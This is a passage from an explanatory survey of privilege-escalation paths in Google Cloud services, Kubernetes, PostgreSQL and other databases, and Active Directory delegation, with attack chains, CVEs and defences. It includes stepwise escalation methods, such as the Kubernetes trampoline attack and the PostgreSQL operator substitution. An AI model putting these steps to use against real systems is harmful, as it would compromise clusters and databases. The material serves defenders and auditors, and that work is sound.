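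| Case | Who writes the work | Who chooses the identity | Who starts it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfusedFunction | The user, in a dependency or build script | Google, through the project's default build account | The user, by deploying a function | Anyone the script sends data to |
| ConfusedComposer | The user, in a Python package | Google, through the same default | The user, by adding the package to an environment | Anyone the script sends data to |
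| ImageRunner | The user, who names the image and supplies the start command | Google, whose service agent fetches the image; the user chooses the account for the container | The user, by updating a service | The user, through the running container |

### Findings from 2026

Researchers continued to find problems of this kind in 2026. The most far-reaching involved Eventarc, which passes events between services. A user with ordinary Eventarc roles could set up a pipeline that authenticated as any service account in the project and sent the account's token to a server the user controlled. In this case the user did name the account, but Eventarc didn't check whether the user had the actAs permission on it.

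The user could also name Eventarc's own service agent, which could create tokens for other accounts. Google fixed the problem by February 2026, according to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Eventarc PE to Service Agent with Pipelines*. Google added the missing check and stopped pipelines from producing tokens for the service agent, which also protected against existing pipelines.

A user with a read-only role could misuse Cloud Monitoring's uptime checks, which send requests to a web service to see whether it responds. These requests could carry the credentials of Monitoring's service agent. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Monitoring PE to Cloud Run* describes how a user could test an uptime check against a private Cloud Run service and so send it requests that the user's own account couldn't make. Google restricted the feature and added permission checks.

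In July 2026 Google fixed two related flaws in Apigee, its service for managing programming interfaces. Tenable's *GCP Apigee PE to Service Agent with API Proxy* reports that someone able to edit and deploy an Apigee proxy could include a script that took the service agent's token. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* shows how an attacker could use that token to replace an analytics table with a stored query. Google's internal accounts would then run the query with their own permissions, which would let the attacker read other customers' files.

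Google responded differently to two findings about Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI systems. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes how someone with permission to update a deployed AI agent could add code to one of its tools and take the credentials of the attached service agent. Those credentials gave access to chat sessions and storage buckets. On clusters running Ray, a system for spreading AI workloads across machines, a user with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could open a shell with full control of the main machine and take a different service agent's token. Google said the services were working as intended but passed the report to its product team.

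In *Double Agents*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also took a service agent's credentials from a deployed AI agent and used them to read every storage bucket in the project. Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account so they can limit the AI agent's permissions.

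## Kubernetes: why permission to create pods is permission to use other accounts

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running containers across many machines. Its basic unit of work is the pod. Unlike AWS and Google Cloud, Kubernetes does not check whether the person launching a pod may use the service account it runs under. Anyone allowed to create pods in one part of an installation can therefore run them under any service account there.

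### Clusters, pods and service accounts

A *cluster* is a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together, and each machine is a *node*. A *pod* is one or more containers that run together on a node. To start a pod, a user sends a description of it to the API server, which handles requests to read or change the cluster. Kubernetes then picks a node, where an agent called the *kubelet* starts the containers.

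Administrators divide a cluster into *namespaces*, often one per team or application. Each pod belongs to a namespace, and so do the service accounts that pods run under and the Secret objects that store passwords and keys.

Most clusters control access through *role-based access control* (RBAC). A role lists permitted actions, such as reading pods, and a role binding grants the role to users, groups or service accounts. A binding covers either one namespace or the whole cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, roles can only add permissions, because RBAC has no rules that deny them. The default policies give almost no permissions to service accounts outside kube-system, the namespace for Kubernetes' own components. Administrators then grant each application the permissions it needs.

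### The field that RBAC doesn't read

A pod's description has a field that names its service account. If the author leaves the field empty, the pod runs under an account called "default". Kubernetes normally places a token for the account among the container's files, and the program inside uses it to send requests to the API server.

When a user asks to create a pod, RBAC checks whether that user may create pods in that namespace. Kubernetes' *Authorization* lists everything the check can consider, including the user, the action, the type of object and the namespace. The service account is a field in the pod's description, so RBAC never checks it against the user's permissions. A user who can create pods can therefore run one as any service account in the namespace, which the notation for effective authority shows as an arrow from the user to each of those accounts.

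The pod can also mount the namespace's secrets and storage volumes. A user who isn't allowed to read a secret can name it in a pod and have the container print its contents or send them elsewhere. Some secrets contain a service account's token, which gives the user a second way to act as that account.

An auditor can miss this when using the Kubernetes command that checks whether a user may perform an action. For a developer who can create pods but has no access to secrets, the command correctly reports that the developer may not list secrets. Like Bob with the password file, the developer still has the authority to list them, because the developer can create a pod that runs under an account with that permission.

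Kubernetes' standard *view* role doesn't let its holders read secrets, because they might obtain service account credentials that way. The standard *edit* role doesn't let its holders see or change roles, but according to the documentation, they can run pods as any service account in the namespace.

Suppose a namespace called shop has a service account, "installer", that can create pods in every namespace. A developer who can only create pods in shop can run one as installer and use installer's token to create a pod in kube-system. If kube-system has an administrator's service account, the new pod can run under it, which may give the developer authority over the whole cluster.

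This problem has been publicly known since at least 2016, when a user asked in a Red Hat Bugzilla discussion how to limit access to service accounts. The developer Jordan Liggitt replied that a role could restrict access to one named account, but that anyone able to create pods with their own images could still get the tokens of the other accounts in the namespace. The Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, revised in April 2026, still lists this as an escalation path.

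### The rule Kubernetes enforces for roles

Kubernetes is much stricter about granting permissions directly. A user can create or change a role only if they already have every permission in it, over at least the same namespace or cluster. For example, someone who can't list secrets across the cluster can't create a cluster-wide role that allows it. A user also needs all of a role's permissions to bind it to someone. The API server enforces these rules even in clusters that don't use RBAC to authorise requests.

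Two permissions, or *verbs*, allow exceptions. The *escalate* verb lets its holder add permissions they lack to a role, and *bind* lets its holder grant an existing role without having its permissions. An administrator can limit *bind* to named roles, much as an AWS administrator can limit PassRole. huecodes' *Kubernetes RBAC Exploitation*, a post on a personal security blog, describes *bind* as easier to overlook than *escalate* because it looks like a routine permission.

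This is the comparison between A(x) and A(y) that AWS doesn't make when someone passes a role. The comparison is simpler in Kubernetes because RBAC rules can only grant permissions, and no separate policy can take them away.

Under this rule, the API server would refuse to let the developer in shop grant themselves backup's role, because the developer can't read secrets. But it would let the developer create a pod that runs as backup, and that pod could read the same secrets and send them to the developer.

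### Deployments, Jobs and other controllers

Most users create pods indirectly, by creating an object that describes the pods they want. A *controller*, a program that is part of Kubernetes, then creates the pods. A Deployment keeps a chosen number of identical pods running, a Job runs pods until a task is finished, and a CronJob starts Jobs on a schedule. Each of these objects contains a pod template, which has a field for the service account.

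1. The user creates a Deployment whose template names the backup account.
2. RBAC checks that the user may create Deployments in the namespace.
3. Controllers read the Deployment and ask the API server to create its pods.
4. RBAC checks that the controller making this request may create pods, which it may. The pods start under the backup account.

A user who can create Deployments or Jobs doesn't need permission to create pods, because the controllers for those objects create the pods. Removing a user's permission to create pods while leaving the permissions for Deployments and Jobs therefore prevents only direct creation. Extensions can add other types of object, each with its own controller, that also result in pods. If a CI system deploys to the cluster, anyone who can change what it deploys can also create pods indirectly.

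Editing an existing Deployment works too. Someone who can do this can change the service account as well as the container image, unlike someone who may only replace a Lambda function's code.

| Arrangement | Who writes the work | Who chooses the identity | Who starts it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pod created directly | The user, who picks the image and command | The same user, from the namespace's service accounts | The user | Anyone who can read the pod's logs, or anyone the code sends data to |
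| New or edited Deployment | The user, in the pod template | The same user, in the same template | A controller, usually within seconds | The same people |
| CronJob | The user, in the pod template | The same user, in the same template | A controller, on the user's schedule | The same people |

Some permissions let a user gain access to a service account without starting a new pod. A user who can run commands inside an existing pod can read the service account's token there, and a user who can request tokens for service accounts doesn't need a pod.

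### Why pods have no such rule

Part of the explanation is probably how Kubernetes divides up its checks. Authorisation uses only attributes common to many web interfaces, so that an organisation can connect an access-control system it already uses elsewhere. *Admission controllers* apply rules about particular fields after authorisation has allowed a request. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rule for roles also depends on an object's contents, and Kubernetes' developers could have written a similar check for pods.

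The rule would work badly for pods because, as on AWS, it would block launches that are meant to add authority. Kubernetes could instead have a permission like AWS's PassRole, which would let an administrator choose which service accounts each user may assign to pods.

Controllers would still be an obstacle. When a controller creates a pod, the API server receives the controller's identity, not that of the user who wrote the Deployment. Under the rule for roles, the controller would need every permission of every pod it creates. Otherwise Kubernetes would have to check the user earlier, on every type of object that can lead to a pod, including types that extensions add later.

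Administrators are instead meant to use the namespace as the boundary. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* says that boundaries within a namespace "should be considered weak" and recommends separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust.

### From the pod to its node

The namespace limits which accounts and secrets a pod can name, but pods from different namespaces often run on the same node. They share the node's operating system kernel, which normally keeps their containers apart. Some system software needs to manage the node itself, so Kubernetes lets a pod's author turn off much of this isolation:

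- A *privileged* container has almost the same access to the node as an administrator logged in to it.
- A pod can join the node's *host namespaces*. (These are a Linux feature for isolating programs and have nothing to do with Kubernetes namespaces.) With the node's process namespace and enough other privileges, the pod can take over programs outside its container. With the network namespace, it can reach services meant only for the node and avoid the cluster's network rules.
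- A *hostPath* volume makes part of the node's file system available in the pod. If the author chooses the top directory, the pod can reach all of the node's files.

A pod author who can't use these settings may still escape from a container through a flaw in the kernel or the container software. *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation* (Avrahami and Ben Hai, 2022) lists several such flaws from that year alone and calls containers a weak security boundary.

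An attacker who controls a node can read the service account tokens of every pod on it, whatever namespace the pods belong to. On a cloud platform, the attacker may also be able to use the virtual machine's cloud permissions. The kubelet has credentials too, but Kubernetes restricts what they can do. The attacker's reach within the cluster therefore depends mostly on which pods are running on the node.

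### From the node to the cluster

Clusters run system pods for tasks such as networking and logging, and some of these pods have extensive permissions. Avrahami and Ben Hai, who worked at Palo Alto Networks, call them *trampolines* because an attacker can use them to jump to the rest of the cluster.

A trampoline is most dangerous when it belongs to a *DaemonSet*, which places a copy of a pod on every node. In a 30-node cluster with one powerful pod, an attacker who takes over a random node has a 1 in 30 chance of finding that pod there, but is certain to find a copy if a DaemonSet runs it.

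In February 2022 Avrahami and Ben Hai examined eight popular platforms as their vendors shipped them. Four were complete Kubernetes products: Microsoft's AKS, AWS's EKS, Google's GKE and Red Hat's OpenShift. The other four, Antrea, Calico, Cilium and Weave Net, provide networking for a cluster. Five of the eight installed a trampoline DaemonSet by default. On four of the platforms, an attacker who escaped from any container could become administrator of the whole cluster.

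The permissions involved often looked harmless. Cilium's DaemonSet could delete pods and update the status of nodes, but couldn't read secrets. The researchers demonstrated an attack in three steps:

1. From a captured node, the attacker uses the DaemonSet's token to report that no other node has room for more pods. The attacker then deletes the pod of Cilium's operator, a more powerful component. Kubernetes creates a replacement on the only node with room, which is the attacker's.
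2. The operator can list secrets. The attacker uses its token to get the token of a built-in controller that combines roles.
3. That controller has the escalate verb. The attacker uses it to add administrator permissions to the controller's own role.

The last step is possible only because the rule for roles has an exception that a part of Kubernetes needs. The second step is harder in newer clusters. Before version 1.24, Kubernetes stored service account tokens as secrets by default, and those tokens didn't expire. Pods in newer clusters get tokens that usually last an hour, although an attacker who stays in the pod can read each replacement.

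### How the vendors fixed their platforms

By August 2022, AKS was the only affected platform without a fix. Unit 42's *Mitigating RBAC-Based Privilege Escalation in Popular Kubernetes Platforms* reported in January 2023 that all the platforms had dealt with the problem, one through an optional add-on.

Some vendors removed permissions from their DaemonSets. Cilium removed its DaemonSet's permission to delete pods because the DaemonSet didn't need it. OpenShift rewrote a function so that its networking DaemonSet no longer had to update nodes. Google moved node updates out of a GKE DaemonSet and into the *control plane*, the central components that run the cluster, and paid the researchers a bounty of $13,022.

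EKS and AKS had a harder problem, because their DaemonSets did need to update nodes. Each pod only had to update its own node, but RBAC couldn't express that limit, so every pod had permission to update every node. An attacker could use this permission to mark every node except the captured one with *taints*, which keep pods away. A powerful pod would then have to restart on the captured node.

EKS added an admission check that stops its DaemonSet from changing taints. The AKS DaemonSet legitimately needed to set taints, so its check lets each pod update only the node it runs on. It can do this because newer service account tokens identify the pod as well as the account.

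These fixes cover only what the vendors install. Yang (2023) found that many third-party applications for Kubernetes also have more permissions than they need, and that an attacker can combine the excess permissions of several applications. Unit 42 warns that an add-on can reintroduce the problem on a platform whose vendor has fixed it.

### Which step each defence stops

An attacker with permission to create pods can move from the pod to other accounts and secrets, from the pod to the node, and from the node to the cluster. Most defences block only one of these steps.

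| Defence | Pod to other accounts and secrets | Pod to node | Node to cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pod Security Standards | No effect on the choice of account | Block the dangerous settings, but not flaws in the kernel | No effect |
| Admission policy on service accounts | Blocks the accounts it covers, but not secrets | No effect | No effect |
| Separate namespace for each trust level | Limits the pod to accounts and secrets of its own level | No effect | No effect |
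| Disabled token mounting | Stops some intruders, but not the pod's author | No effect | Leaves fewer tokens on the node |
| Weaker system pods, or separate nodes for powerful ones | No effect | No effect | Leaves the attacker with less useful tokens |

The Pod Security Standards define three levels of rules for pods, called Privileged, Baseline and Restricted. Privileged allows everything, while the other two block privileged containers, host namespaces and hostPath volumes. A built-in admission controller applies a level to each namespace and checks the pods themselves, including those that a Deployment creates. But a pod can meet the Restricted standard and still run as the most powerful service account in its namespace.

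The level depends on a label on the namespace, so a user who can edit the namespace may be able to set a looser level. A user who can create cluster-wide storage volumes can also make one that points to a node's files, so Kubernetes recommends giving that permission only to trusted administrators.

An admission policy can partly supply the missing launch check. Cloud Custodian's *Restrict Service Account Usage* gives a short policy that rejects any pod naming a particular account. Stakater's *Restricting Service Accounts per Tenant* describes a product that applies a list of forbidden accounts to pods, Deployments, Jobs and several other types of object. The product treats an empty account name as "default", so an author can't avoid a ban on the default account by leaving the field blank.

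Both example policies forbid an account to everyone wherever they apply, whereas PassRole can allow a role to one developer and not to another. To distinguish between users, a policy has to check the Deployment when the user submits it, because a controller makes the later request to create the pod. A list of forbidden accounts also omits powerful accounts created later. And if a secret in the namespace contains an account's token, the pod's author can mount the secret without naming the account.

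Attackers may also be able to remove or avoid the policy. Administrators usually store admission policies in the cluster, where a sufficiently privileged user can delete them. A beta feature in version 1.37, released in August (Kubernetes, 2026), lets the API server load policies from files on its own disk, and these can prevent users from changing the policies stored in the cluster. This protects a policy on service accounts, but an administrator still has to write that policy.

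A user can also get around admission policies with a permission called nodes/proxy, which gives access to the kubelet. It lets them run commands in any pod on the nodes it covers, without going through admission control or audit logging. Even permission to "get" nodes/proxy, which looks read-only, is enough to do this. Kubernetes strengthened its warning about this in January 2026.

Separate namespaces do the most to limit which accounts a pod's author can use. In the example, the administrator could move installer and backup to a namespace where only the operations team can create pods. The developer could then run pods only as default or web, but could still mount the secrets stored in shop. Backup could still read those secrets too, because a role binding can name a service account from another namespace. Unless the administrator also gives the operations team's pods their own nodes, a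 process that escapes its container in a shop pod may find installer's token on the same machine.

Administrators can tell Kubernetes not to place a service account's token in the pods that use the account. This helps when an attacker breaks into an existing application that never needed the token. Securitricks' *Understanding Current Threats to Kubernetes Environments* (2026), a summary of Unit 42's research, describes attackers stealing tokens from compromised containers. Turning the token off for the service account doesn't stop someone who can create pods, because they can turn it back on in the pod's own settings, which override the account's.

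Reducing the number of people who can create pods limits all three steps. The CIS benchmark, a widely used security checklist that Trend Micro reproduces, recommends keeping that group as small as possible. To follow this advice fully, an administrator has to include everyone who can create or edit Deployments, Jobs and other objects that cause Kubernetes to create pods. In many clusters, that includes most developers.

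## Databases: functions that run with their owner's rights

A function stored in a database usually runs with either its caller's permissions (*invoker's rights*) or its owner's (*definer's rights*). The owner is normally the user who created the function. With invoker's rights, the function can do only what the caller could do directly. Definer's rights are the database equivalent of Unix's setuid bit.

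### A function that checks passwords

The *CREATE FUNCTION* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has an example function called check_password. It takes a user name and a password, looks up the stored password for that user and returns true if the passwords match. The stored passwords are in a table called pwds, which other users can't read. The table is inside a *schema* (a named container for tables, functions and other objects) called admin.

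PostgreSQL functions run with the caller's rights by default, so the author marks this one SECURITY DEFINER. It can then read the table for callers who can't, and each call reveals only whether one guess was right. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* (2019) describes another such function, which lets a user export data to files in a single directory. Without it, the user would need permission to write files anywhere the database server can.

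check_password refers to its table as "pwds", without naming the schema. PostgreSQL resolves such a name by searching a list of schemas, the *search path*, in order and taking the first match. Any user can change the search path for their own session. check_password is safe because its definition sets a fixed path that replaces the caller's while it runs. This path lists admin first, then the schema for temporary tables.

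Without the fixed search path, a caller can make the function read a temporary table instead of the real one. PostgreSQL normally searches the temporary schema first, and almost anyone can create tables there. The caller creates a table called pwds containing a password they chose. The function then accepts that password, and an application that relies on the result might log the caller in as someone else.

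A caller can do much more by replacing the equals sign. PostgreSQL lets users define their own operators, each of which calls a function:

1. The attacker finds a schema in which they may create objects, and writes a function there that gives their account more permissions.
2. The attacker defines an equals operator in the same schema that calls this function.
3. The attacker puts that schema ahead of PostgreSQL's built-in objects in the search path and calls check_password.
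4. To compare the passwords, check_password uses the attacker's operator, and the attacker's function runs with the permissions of check_password's owner.

CYBERTEC demonstrated this attack on a function that was owned by a superuser, read no tables and used only the plus operator. The attacker replaced that operator with a function that made an ordinary user a superuser. PostgreSQL would have refused to change the account if the attacker had called the replacement function directly.

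The fake table makes check_password a confused deputy, but only lets the caller get a wrong answer from it. The fake operator makes the function run any code the caller supplies with its owner's rights, so anyone allowed to call it can gain the owner's authority.

### The 2007 advisory

On 13 February 2007, Eisentraut issued *Advisory on possibly insecure security definer functions* on behalf of PostgreSQL's core team. The advisory warned that attackers could probably exploit a large fraction of existing security definer functions, because even arithmetic operators were affected. It attributed the problem to poor programming, a design mistake and inadequate documentation.

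The team did not plan a security release and told users to set a safe search path in each function. One user asked which functions would get the new setting, and Eisentraut replied that users had to fix every function themselves. Another user, Tomasz Ostrowski, warned that a fixed path wasn't enough in some common configurations.

PostgreSQL later released updates for every version back to 7.3. They let a function's author move the temporary schema to the end of the search path. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2007-2138*, its entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, notes that securing a function takes both the update and a change to the function's definition.

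Function authors have other ways to control how names are resolved, but these are less reliable. They can write the schema in front of every table, function and operator, but Eisentraut and CYBERTEC both advise against relying on this because it is easy to miss one. Setting a search path on a user's account doesn't help, since the user can change it before calling the function. PostgreSQL also has a newer form of function body, and it resolves the names in that body when the function is created. This works only for functions written in SQL, and any functions they call may still look up names at run time.

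The problem is worse for *extensions*, packages that add features to a database. A superuser usually installs them and so owns their functions. *Addressing SECURITY DEFINER Function Vulnerabilities in PostgreSQL Extensions* (Sharma, 2024) proposed giving these functions a safe path automatically. Other developers liked the idea but disagreed about how to do it. Jeff Davis asked what would happen to functions that depend on the caller's path, and worried about ending up with two behaviours permanently. The PostgreSQL 18 manual still tells authors to set the path themselves.

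### Code planted for a superuser to run

Invoker's rights protect a function's owner from its callers, but they let whoever wrote the function use a caller's authority. If a superuser calls an ordinary user's function, the function runs with superuser permissions, just as a Solitaire program runs with all the authority of the person playing it.

The superuser may call a function without knowing it. A *trigger* runs a function when someone changes a table. A row-level security policy, which decides which rows a user may see, can call a function whenever someone reads the table. An index can store the result of a function, such as a name converted to lower case, and PostgreSQL runs that function each time it builds or updates the index.

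PostgreSQL's *Function Security* warns that triggers, policies and functions let users "Trojan horse others with relative ease". It describes tight control over who can define objects as the strongest protection. Where that isn't practical, it recommends writing queries that use only objects with trusted owners.

A superuser can't follow that advice during maintenance, because maintenance commands have to process everyone's tables. PostgreSQL therefore has a protection called a *security-restricted operation*. While a maintenance command works on a table, PostgreSQL runs the table's functions as the table's owner and limits what they can change in the session.

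According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2022-1552* (2022), several maintenance commands turned on this protection too late or not at all. One of them was autovacuum, a background process that cleans up tables automatically. An attacker needed only permission to create lasting objects in one schema:

1. The attacker creates a table with an index that calls the attacker's function.
2. Autovacuum reaches the table, or a superuser rebuilds the index.
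3. PostgreSQL runs the function before switching to the table owner's identity, so the function has superuser permissions.

Because autovacuum runs regularly, the attacker didn't have to persuade anyone to do anything. PostgreSQL fixed the problem in May 2022. Administrators who couldn't update had to turn off autovacuum and avoid running the affected commands or restoring backups made with the standard tool. PostgreSQL warned that this might quickly degrade performance. In the message that accompanied the fix, PostgreSQL said that someone who runs such a command shouldn't have to trust every user who can create objects.

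| Arrangement | Who writes the work | Who chooses the identity | Who starts it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check_password with a fixed path | Its owner | The same owner, by marking it SECURITY DEFINER | Anyone who may execute it | The caller, who gets true or false |
| check_password without a fixed path | Its owner, but the caller can supply an operator | The same owner | The caller | The caller, or anyone the new code sends data to |
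| Planted index function before the 2022 fix | The table's owner | PostgreSQL, which failed to switch from the superuser in time | Autovacuum, or a superuser doing maintenance | Anyone the code sends data to; it can also raise its author's permissions |

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Hosted databases can have the same problem. In November 2025, AWS (2025) reported a flaw in five of its drivers (the software applications use to connect to a database) for Aurora PostgreSQL, its hosted version of the database. A user with few permissions could create a function that would run with the permissions of other users, who might have rds_superuser, the most powerful role AWS gives its customers.

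AWS's workaround was to remove the `public` schema from the search path. This suggests that the drivers called functions without naming a schema and could run the attacker's version. The flaw was in the drivers, not the database service, so customers had to update the drivers in their own applications.

Three sets of updates to PostgreSQL itself in 2026 fixed related flaws. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-6472* (2026) describes one fixed in May. When a user created certain data types, PostgreSQL didn't check whether they could create objects in the schema where it put part of the result. Other people's queries could then find the attacker's type and run functions the attacker had chosen, even if an administrator had restricted who could create objects in that schema.

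In August, PostgreSQL fixed a flaw that affected backups made with pg_dump, which writes out each object's definition as SQL. PostgreSQL copied part of some definitions into this output without quoting it. According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-15741* (2026), an object's owner could use this to run SQL as a superuser.

Another August fix involved amcheck, an extension that checks for damaged indexes. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) explains that amcheck ran index functions as the table's owner to protect the person running the check. But amcheck kept that person's search path, so they could redirect names inside the functions and run their own code as the table's owner. By default only superusers can use amcheck, so the flaw mattered only where superusers had given others access.

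The November release fixed 52 vulnerabilities, many of them memory errors unrelated to planted code. One flaw was in the maintenance program vacuumdb, which let a database's owner run code as whoever had started the program with an option for tables that lack statistics (PostgreSQL, 2026). Another was in the protection for maintenance commands. Code running under that protection could leave a data type in the temporary schema, where later queries in the same session would find it.

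### How other databases choose the identity

PostgreSQL makes the creator of a function its owner, so a new definer's-rights function can't have more permissions than its author. To make it run as someone else, the author must transfer it to them. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) for November explains that, since version 16, a user can give an object to another role (an account or group) only if they can switch to that role. One command for transferring objects in bulk did not apply this launch check correctly until the November update.

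Only a PostgreSQL function's owner, or a member of the owning role, can replace its code. This prevents an attack that works on AWS, where someone who can edit a Lambda function but can't pass its role can replace the function's code and run it with that role's permissions.

In **Oracle**, the AUTHID property sets whose rights a function runs with. Oracle prefers invoker's rights but keeps definer's rights as the default for compatibility with older code. Oracle's *Invoker's Rights and Definer's Rights (AUTHID Property)* explains that when a definer's-rights function starts, the owner becomes the current user and names are resolved in the owner's schema, so a caller can't redirect a table name as in PostgreSQL. The code runs as the owner of the schema that contains it, so creating a function to run as another user requires the right to create code in that user's schema.

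Oracle also has a check to protect callers of invoker's-rights functions. Suppose a developer writes such a function and an administrator calls it. Before running the code, Oracle checks that the developer has the INHERIT PRIVILEGES privilege on the administrator's account, or a broader one that covers all accounts. If not, the call fails. *Fine-Tune Privilege Management* (Feuerstein, 2017) presents this as a way to stop less privileged authors from taking advantage of more privileged callers. Unlike the PassRole check, Oracle's check happens each time the function runs and concerns the function's author, not the person starting the work. Granting INHERIT PRIVILEGES on an account to PUBLIC, which means every user, removes the protection for that account.

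In Microsoft's SQL Server, an author can add an EXECUTE AS clause that names the account a procedure will run under. According to Microsoft's *EXECUTE AS clause (Transact-SQL)*, the author needs the IMPERSONATE permission on that account to create or modify such a procedure. This check closely resembles PassRole. People who call the procedure need only permission to execute it.

SQL Server also has *ownership chaining*. If a procedure and a table have the same owner, SQL Server lets the procedure read or change the table without checking the caller's permissions on it. Someone who can edit another user's procedure can therefore access that user's tables even if the procedure has no EXECUTE AS clause. Ownership chaining doesn't apply to queries that the procedure assembles as text while it runs.

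An identity assumed through EXECUTE AS normally gives a procedure no permissions outside its own database. The TRUSTWORTHY setting can remove this limit. Suppose a server's administrator owns a database called sales, and a developer has full control of sales only. The developer can create a procedure that runs as the database's owner. If TRUSTWORTHY is on, the server accepts the owner's identity outside sales too, so the developer can act as the server's administrator.

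*Module signing* avoids this setting. An administrator signs a procedure with a certificate and grants permissions to an account tied to that certificate. The procedure then runs with the caller's permissions plus that account's. SQLServerCentral says that with EXECUTE AS, the user instead becomes "an entirely different account". Oracle has a feature similar to signing that lets an administrator grant a role directly to a function.

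MySQL uses definer's rights by default, and a DEFINER clause can name the account whose rights apply. MySQL's *Stored Object Access Control* explains that users can name only their own account unless they have the SET_ANY_DEFINER privilege. That privilege lets them name almost any account, much like an AWS developer who may pass every role. Only users who also have the SYSTEM_USER privilege can name an account that has it.

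MySQL even accepts an account that doesn't exist as the owner of a function. If an administrator later created an account with that name for another purpose, that account would become the function's owner. MySQL normally refuses to create such an account unless the administrator has a further privilege.

| Database | Default identity | Who can make code run as another account | Whose permissions a trigger uses |
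|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL 16 and later | The caller | Someone who can switch to that role | Those of whoever sets it off, unless its function has definer's rights |
| Oracle | The owner | Someone who can create code in that account's schema | The owner's |
| SQL Server | The caller | Someone with IMPERSONATE on that account | Those of whoever sets it off, unless the trigger names another account |
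| MySQL | The definer | Someone with SET_ANY_DEFINER | The definer's |

An attacker who plants a trigger for a superuser to fire gains no extra permissions in Oracle or MySQL if the trigger runs under the attacker's own account. In PostgreSQL and SQL Server, the trigger can use the superuser's permissions.

### Testing the defences

Suppose a PostgreSQL database has 200 users, all of whom can create operators in some schema. A superuser owns the function check_password and forgot to set its search path. PostgreSQL lets everyone execute a new function by default, so all 200 users can become superusers.

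If the superuser revokes this default and lets only 3 users call the function, those 3 can still take over the database. PostgreSQL's documentation recommends making the change in the same transaction that creates the function, so that nobody can call it before access is restricted.

Giving ownership of the function to a role that can only read pwds limits the damage more. An attacker could then read every password in the table but couldn't become a superuser. Oracle's *Managing Security for Definer's Rights and Invoker's Rights* similarly recommends keeping definer's-rights code in its own schema with few or no privileges. The function still needs access to whatever it is meant to protect, so this defence can't make it harmless.

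Only the fixed search path removes the flaw. Even then, callers can use the function to guess passwords, which is a good reason to limit who may call it. CYBERTEC recommends both measures, and also stopping untrusted users from creating objects in any schema.

Signing protects a SQL Server procedure against later changes, because editing the procedure removes its signature and the extra permissions that go with it. But signing doesn't show that the original code was safe. If the procedure builds a query from text supplied by the caller, the caller may be able to insert commands that run with the certificate's permissions.

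These measures do little against code an attacker has planted. Revoking the right to execute a function doesn't stop a superuser from running it, and giving the function a weak owner has no effect if it runs with the superuser's permissions. A fixed path in the function doesn't help when the attacker wrote the function. The superuser can set a safe path for their session, which would have stopped the attack on AWS's drivers, but an index calls the attacker's function regardless of the path.

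Administrators can limit who may create objects, install updates promptly and use a less privileged account for work that doesn't need a superuser. They also have to review code already in the database. The MySQL manual warns that a trigger or scheduled event with a powerful definer stays dangerous after its creator loses the right to create such objects. MySQL's system tables list each object's definer, so an administrator can find those that run under powerful accounts.

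## Active Directory: services that may act as any user

Active Directory is Microsoft's directory of the users, computers and groups in an organisation's Windows network. Its *delegation* feature lets one service send requests to another in a user's name. An attacker who abuses delegation sends requests to a server in the name of someone with more permissions there, and the server carries them out. The attacker doesn't need to get code running under a stronger account.

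### Accounts and tickets

An Active Directory *domain* is a set of accounts and computers that an organisation manages together. *Domain controllers* are the servers that store the directory and check logins. Every user and computer has an entry in the directory, called an object, and an access list on each object determines who may change its attributes.

Most logins use Kerberos, a protocol based on encrypted tickets. Shamir (2019), in *Wagging the Dog*, outlines how a user reaches a service such as a database:

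1. The user's computer encrypts the current time with a key derived from the user's password. The domain controller checks the result and returns a *ticket-granting ticket* (TGT), which is valid for a limited time.
2. The computer sends the TGT back and asks for a *service ticket* for the database.
3. The computer gives the service ticket to the database, which reads the user's identity and groups from it and decides what to allow.

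The domain controller encrypts the important part of a service ticket with a key of the account that runs the service, so the user can't alter that part. The controller finds the account through a *service principal name* (SPN), a label that links a service to an account.

### A web server that needs a database

Suppose a clerk opens a payroll web page, and the web server has to fetch records from a database on another machine. The clerk's service ticket works only for the web server, so the web server can't use it to log in to the database. The web server could query the database under its own account, but that account would need access to everyone's records, and a crafted request could make the web server a confused deputy. If the web server queries the database as the clerk, the database can apply the clerk's permissions.

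Windows 2000 offered only *unconstrained delegation*. SpecterOps' *Another Word on Delegation* explains that the domain controller puts a copy of the user's TGT into any service ticket for a server with this setting. The server keeps the copy and can use it to contact any service in the domain as that user. Anyone who takes over the server can do the same with every TGT it holds.

Instead of waiting for an important account to connect, an attacker can make the Windows print service on another computer connect to a chosen machine, as the researcher Lee Christensen showed. If the chosen machine has unconstrained delegation, it receives the other computer's TGT.

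### Constrained delegation

Windows Server 2003 introduced *constrained delegation*. On the web server's account, an administrator lists the services that the server may contact on behalf of users. Shamir calls this an outgoing form of trust, so the list can be called the *outgoing list*. The web server then uses one or both of two Kerberos extensions, S4U2Self and S4U2Proxy (S4U stands for "Service for User").

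With S4U2Proxy, the web server sends the domain controller the service ticket it received from the clerk and asks for a ticket to the database in the clerk's name. The domain controller checks that the database is on the web server's outgoing list. The clerk's ticket is evidence that the clerk connected to the web server.

If the clerk logged in through an ordinary web form, there is no such ticket. The web server can use S4U2Self to obtain one:

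1. The clerk logs in to the web page with a password.
2. The web server uses S4U2Self to ask the domain controller for a ticket to the web server itself in the clerk's name. It supplies the clerk's user name but no proof that the clerk has logged in.
3. The web server uses S4U2Proxy to exchange that ticket for one to the database.
4. The database receives a ticket in the clerk's name and applies the clerk's permissions.

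Microsoft calls this *protocol transition*. The administrator can forbid it by choosing "Kerberos only" for the web server. S4U2Self still returns a ticket, but the domain controller doesn't mark it *forwardable*, and S4U2Proxy with an outgoing list requires a forwardable ticket.

If the administrator allows protocol transition, someone who takes over the web server can act as almost any user in the domain, including people who have never opened the payroll page. According to Microsoft's specification, the user doesn't request the delegation and can't detect it. The attacker could query the database under these users' identities, but couldn't use them on servers missing from the outgoing list.

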